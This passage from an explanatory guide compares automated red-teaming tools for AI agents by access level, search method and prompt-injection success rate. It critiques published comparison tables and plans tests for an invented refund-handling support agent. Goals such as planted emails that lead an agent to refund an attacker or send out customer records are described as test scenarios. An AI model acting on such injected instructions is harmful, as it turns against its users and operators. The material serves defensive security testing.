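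This is the best evidence so far that varied attacks make better training data, but PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most scenarios (70.5% on Qwen3-4B) and produced the most injections (8,299), so variety may not explain the whole result. A cleaner experiment would train on equal numbers of injections from each attacker.

Yin, Geng and colleagues report that training PISmith on a wider range of tasks also raised its single-attempt success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B from 87% to 99%. Nobody has yet trained a model on AUTOPI's injections, so it is unknown whether covering 31 techniques instead of 22 would produce a safer agent.

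## Building and reading a comparison table

The table below compares twelve of the frameworks, chosen to include every level of access and every main kind of search. "Not reported" means that the information was missing from the sources used for the table, not that the answer is no. Percentages are attack success rates unless the cell specifies another measure.

| Framework | What a person still does | Access | Weakness targeted | Kind of search | Strongest result (target; budget) | Limits the authors state | Limits found by others | Code public? |
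|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Picks probes, reads results | Black-box | Faults in a model's replies | Fixed list | Not reported | Not reported | Doesn't adapt after a refusal (Dheekonda and colleagues) | Yes |
| PyRIT | Sets goals and strategy, connects the agent | Black-box | Faults in replies over several turns | Attacker model and scorer | Not reported | Not reported | No built-in view of tool calls (Cloud Security Alliance) | Yes |
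| Promptfoo | Lists target and tests | Black-box | Depends on the chosen plugins | Generated attacks, several turns | Leaked a secret memo (Clawith on GLM-4.7; 5 messages, one run) | Not reported | Got no key from Letta Code in 10 messages (*GreyZone*) | Yes |
| Dreadnode's agent | States goals, checks findings | Black-box | Jailbreaks, in the case study | Agent picks ready-made methods | 401 of 674 attacks (Llama Scout; 7,727 trials) | Full test takes days; scorers err | Target says little about frontier systems (Help Net Security) | Commercial product |
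| AutoDojo | Supplies goals and test bed | Black-box | Planted text | Model revises ranked texts | 28.0% past PIGuard (GPT-4o-mini; 6 rounds) | Single runs; no workspace suite | One text behind all four successes on Haiku 5.5 (Damianakis and Psounis) | Yes |
| PIMiner | Supplies goals and practice scenarios | Grey-box in training, black-box in use | Planted text | Library of strategies | 86.7% of 30 scenarios (Gemini 2.5 Pro; 10 attempts) | Relies on Claude models | Two strategies supply about 80% of examples (Damianakis and Psounis) | Yes |
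| AUTOPI | Supplies goals, writes an adapter | Grey-box | Planted text | Catalogue sweep, then rewrites | 31 of 34 techniques (Qwen3.6-35B; 529 attempts) | Two targets, one attacker model, one catalogue | Not reported | Yes |
| VeriGrey | Supplies goals, wraps the tools | Grey-box (tool log) | Planted text, malicious skills | Fuzzing guided by tool calls | 81.7% of goals (Qwen3-235B; 100 runs per user task) | Not reported | At most 0.7% on Gemini 3.7 Flash (He, Mitra and colleagues) | Not reported |
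| AgentFuzz | Confirms findings | Grey-box (program code) | Flaws in the agent's code | Fuzzing guided by code and a model's rating | 34 flaws (20 open-source agents; 5 minutes per dangerous call) | Missed 1 of 83 calls checked | Not reported | Not reported |
| GCG for agents | Sets an objective for each defence | White-box | Planted text | Gradient-guided token swaps | Above 50% against every defence (Vicuna-7B, Llama3-8B; budget not reported) | Weaker in long contexts | TAP did about twice as well on Qwen3-4B (Hofer and colleagues) | Yes |
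| Climbing the Hill | Chooses training targets | Black-box | Planted text | Trained attacker | 45.0% (GPT-5.6-Terra; 10 attempts) | Training for every new target is expensive | Over 99% of successes claim authority (Damianakis and Psounis) | Yes |
| GPT-Red | Sets tasks, goals and rules | Grey-box | Planted text, direct injections | Attacker trained by self-play | 84% (GPT-5.1; budget not reported) | People may find attacks it misses | Not reported | No |

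### What each column can support

The columns on the person's work, access, weakness, search and code mostly describe how a tool is designed. A reader can check them in the documentation or the software, and they stay the same whichever agent the tool attacks. They are most useful for ruling tools out. A team without access to its model's weights can't run GCG on that model, and nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red. But these columns don't show whether a tool finds anything. For example, AgentFuzz reads program code, but the evidence that it finds flaws there is the 34 that have been confirmed.

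The access column is harder to fill in than it looks, because authors define access levels differently. Shahriar and colleagues count an attacker who knows the agent's instructions or tool descriptions as grey-box. The entries in this table are based on what the attacker sees rather than on the authors' labels, so AUTOPI appears as grey-box.

Public code lets outsiders run a tool, but they may not be able to repeat the work that produced it. The attacker from Climbing the Hill is public, but according to Damianakis and Psounis, its makers trained it against paid frontier models and don't report the cost. Publishing code also exposes a tool to criticism. The table lists no limits reported by outsiders for GPT-Red, partly because no outsider can test it.

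Each measurement in the results column holds only for the conditions named beside it, and small differences in those conditions can change a rate a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 30.7% success rate for fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, while Ma and colleagues measured 58.6% with AgentDojo's fixed template on the same model. Part of the gap is probably because Ma and colleagues left out the workspace suite.

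Even a well-described measurement can mislead when it is chosen for being the highest. PIMiner's cell would read 3.3% instead of 86.7% if the target were Claude Opus 4.5, with the same 30 scenarios and ten attempts. A "strongest result" shows that a tool can break a particular target, but doesn't predict how well it will work against another.

Even a perfect attacker may not score 100%, because an agent that can't carry out a task for its own user is unlikely to do so for an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis estimated this ceiling by giving the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, up to 50 times, and counting the scenarios in which it succeeded at least once. Few other papers estimate a ceiling, so a reported rate of 60% might be close to the highest possible.

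The two columns of limits contain only what someone chose to report. An author who lists many weaknesses may be more candid than one who lists none. An empty cell for outside criticism can mean that a tool is new (as AUTOPI is), that it is private, or that nobody has tried it. Counting the entries would therefore penalise the tools that people have studied most.

A summary chart by Damianakis and Psounis mixes design facts, measurements and claims. It ranks AUTOPI and three rivals on coverage, success rate, training, cost per attempt and flexibility. AUTOPI needs no training, which is a design fact. Coverage, success rate and cost are measurements on one target. Flexibility is a claim, because AUTOPI's makers defined it as the ability to choose a search strategy, which is the feature they had built. Climbing the Hill might have used success at the first attempt as the fifth criterion instead,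 because its attacker leads AUTOPI on that measure by 42.6% to 10.4%.

AUTOPI's row in that chart also combines two runs with different settings. The 31 techniques come from one run, and the 86.9% success rate comes from another that covered only 20. Damianakis and Psounis explain this in notes under the chart, but a reader who copies the row without the notes will wrongly present both figures as results of the same run.

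### Who filled in the published tables

With any published comparison, it helps to ask who filled in the cells, what they used, and when.

Surveys cover the most work, and their table entries come from reading other people's papers. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and gave many of them about a sentence each. For example, they report over 60% "exploitation success across models" for a system called Co-RedTeam, without naming the models or the number of attempts. The survey is useful for finding papers and for its counts of what researchers study, but its one-line results can't go into a comparison as they stand.

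Shahriar and colleagues also compare their survey with eight others on four topics: applications, threats, defences and benchmarks. Only theirs gets full marks on all four, partly because the first column covers how security teams use agents, the subject they set out to add. The marks may well be accurate, but they show which topics a survey includes, not how well it treats them.

Summaries of a result often omit the conditions under which it was obtained. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) says that adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against eight defences. This appears to refer to the white-box attacks by Zhan and colleagues, which exceeded 50% against each defence on small open-weight models. A reader who sees only this summary could conclude that an outsider has an even chance of breaking any of these defences in a commercial product.

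Another line in the same survey lists 94.4% of leading agents as vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3% to backdoors in retrieved documents, and 100% to attacks that exploit trust between agents. These figures would be consistent with 17, 15 and 18 out of 18 agents, but the line doesn't include a total. They are percentages of agents, not of attacks, so they don't belong in a column of attack success rates.

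The Infosys review *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that a success rate can change from one session to the next and that comparing applications on a vague rate can mislead. Even so, its table of five benchmarks lists high success for JailBench, a set of Chinese-language jailbreaks, without naming the models attacked. The table also has a column for each benchmark's "key strength" but none for weaknesses.

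Tool indexes use easier sources. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. Its editors took licences, release dates and GitHub stars (bookmarks by users) directly from GitHub on November 9, 2026. Readers can rely on these facts as of that date and recheck them in a minute. The editors state that they have no laboratory results and that the list doesn't rank tools by test score.

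The "best fit" and "what it covers" columns deserve more caution, because the editors drew on each project's own documents and announcements. For example, the index lists A.I.G, an open-source tool from Tencent, as able to scan agent skills and MCP servers (programs that supply tools to agents). This would help with poisoned tools, which few frameworks test for, but the index includes no evidence of how many A.I.G finds.

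Stars and release dates are also poor substitutes for results. Promptfoo has about 27,000 stars and AgentDojo about 1,000, even though most research papers on attacking agents use AgentDojo. DeepTeam's latest release is a year old, but its developers were still changing the code in October 2026. These facts suggest how popular a project is and whether anyone maintains it, which a buyer may want to know.

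Vendors give the least information. In Help Net Security's *Vijil DART tests AI agents for security flaws and policy violations*, Vijil says that its tool DART achieved 1.5 times the attack success rate of its "closest competitor" and did better on nine of twelve tasks. The announcement names the benchmark but omits the competitor's name, the target model, the number of attempts, the two success rates and the date of the test.

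A ratio of 1.5 could mean 60% against 40%, or 3% against 2%. The number of attempts matters too, because DART retries as often as its user asks. The benchmark, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), comes with its own red-teaming agent, and the competitor could be that agent or a commercial product. If each task were a coin toss between two equally good tools, a given tool would win at least nine of the twelve about 7% of the time. Vijil's claim may be true, but nobody outside the company can check it or apply it to another agent.

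### Common faults

Many lists mix tools that attack agents with agents that attack networks. Shahriar and colleagues' red-teaming section covers PentestGPT, CAI and similar agents that attack networks, as its heading makes clear. Copying those names into a list of ways to test an agent is a mistake.

Some lists of tools also include benchmarks. Agent Security Index, for example, includes AgentDojo, which doesn't search for new attacks. AutoDojo is harder to classify because Ma and colleagues call it a benchmark, although it writes its own injections. A practical way to classify software is by whether it can produce an attack that nobody had written before the run. If it can't, it should be marked "fixed list" in a column for search.

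The most tempting mistake in reading a comparison table is to compare success rates from different tests. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, lists GOAT with a success rate of 97% and AutoRedTeamer with a success rate "20% higher" than existing methods. The first figure is a rate and the second is a difference between rates, so readers can't tell from the list which tool does better.

Differing budgets also make results hard to compare when authors copy their rivals' figures. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* (2026) describes a jailbreaking method from the bank Capital One, which chooses among combinations of known requests and tactics. After 10,000 practice trials, the method found a jailbreak for nearly every request in a standard set, with up to 150 attempts at each. The figures for TAP, PAIR and another rival came from earlier publications, whose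 authors had set their own budgets.

"Black-box" often describes only the last phase of an attack. PIMiner, for example, needs inside access to build its library and is black-box only after that. A buyer who can offer only a chat window could still use the finished library, but couldn't build a new one for an unusual agent. The table cell therefore needs an access entry for each phase.

Tables also tend to list strengths described by a tool's makers beside limits described by its competitors, and the table above shares this fault. The complaint about garak comes from Dreadnode, which sells a rival product, and the complaints about three of the attackers come from the makers of AUTOPI. Competitors have good reason to look closely, so their criticism can be correct, but they also choose the test conditions.

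Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo against four other methods but gave those methods fewer agent runs than they normally use. AutoDojo also started its search from texts that two of the other methods had produced. It would be unfair for a comparison table to present the four methods' low success rates in that test as a general limit on their performance.

A comparison table needs a date for both the tool and the target, because outdated rows are easy to miss. Dreadnode's case study appeared in May 2026, but its target dates from April 2025, and Help Net Security pointed out at the time that the result is weak evidence about current frontier systems. The tool had also changed by November. The paper describes more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms, while Agent Security Index lists more than 70 attack methods and 600 transforms.

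### One team's choice

In this invented example, a company's support staff use an agent to read customers' emails, look up orders and issue refunds. The company rents the model the agent runs on, so it has no access to the model's weights. It can log tool calls, and it has a test copy of the agent with made-up customers. Its budget covers 6,000 runs.

Agent Security Index suggests five questions for a buyer:

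- Can the tool attack the real application and not just the model?
- Does it cover instructions planted in documents, web pages and tool output?
- Can it hold a conversation over several turns?
- Do its results fit a framework that auditors know?
- Can it run automatically with every release?

These are sensible design questions, but they don't cover how the tool decides that an attack worked. This team should add that question, because the agent may issue a refund without mentioning it in its reply.

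Because the main danger is text planted in an email, six of the twelve rows remain after the team removes GCG and GPT-Red: AutoDojo, PIMiner, AUTOPI, VeriGrey, Climbing the Hill, and Promptfoo with suitable plugins. AutoDojo supports only benchmarks built on AgentDojo, according to Damianakis and Psounis, so the team would have to rebuild its agent there. Before using VeriGrey, it would need to check whether the code is available. AgentFuzz tests for a different weakness and is worth a separate test if any of the agent's tools run code or query a database.

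The choice among the rest depends on what the team pays for. Damianakis and Psounis compared processor time, and AUTOPI used by far the least per attempt. This team pays for every run of the agent, no matter what generates the attack, so the success rate per attempt should matter more to it. Against Qwen3.6-35B, Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios at the first attempt and PIMiner 31.9%. PIMiner's attacker also generates far more text per attempt, which the team would have to pay for separately or produce on its own hardware.

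Climbing the Hill is therefore a reasonable first attacker, but it isn't enough on its own. The released version writes all its texts in advance, doesn't react to the agent's failures, and relies heavily on claims to authority. A single sweep of AUTOPI's catalogue adds variety. On AgentDojo, the sweep's 230 labelled successes used 26 techniques, while 788 successes by Climbing the Hill used 21.

The team picks ten ordinary tasks and three harmful goals: refunding the attacker, sending a customer's record to an outside address, and cancelling an order. Pairing each task with each goal gives 30 scenarios.

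| Step | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks without an attack | 10 tasks × 5 | 50 |
| Harmful goals as direct requests from the user | 3 goals × 10 | 30 |
| One plain injection, repeated | 30 scenarios × 10 | 300 |
| Climbing the Hill | 30 scenarios × 40 | 1,200 |
| AUTOPI, one sweep | 30 scenarios × 133 | 3,990 |
| Repeats and rewrites | What remains | 430 |
| Total | | 6,000 |

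The first two steps take few runs and prevent a common misreading. If the agent can't issue a large refund even when its user asks for one, a failed injection isn't evidence that it resists injections. Comparing the two attackers with the plain injection shows how much they add to simple repetition. Both attackers can stop at the first success in a scenario, so the last row will usually be more than 430 runs. The team can use those runs to repeat the texts that worked and rewrite the failures that came closest to succeeding, according to the log.

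AUTOPI needs a small adapter that lists the scenarios, plants each text, runs the agent once and returns the outcome with the transcript. The team has to write the adapter and a program that checks whether the refund, email or cancellation happened. Climbing the Hill needs similar code. With only 2,000 runs, the team should keep the 30 scenarios, drop the sweep and use the saved runs for Climbing the Hill and rewrites, because AUTOPI would use most of the budget on about a dozen scenarios.

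After fixing the vulnerabilities it finds, the team can replay the successful attack texts with every release. Promptfoo suits this job, and its community edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which the team may want to consider if it uses the results to choose between OpenAI and another supplier. The team should also set aside part of next year's budget to search for new attacks when its supplier changes the model.
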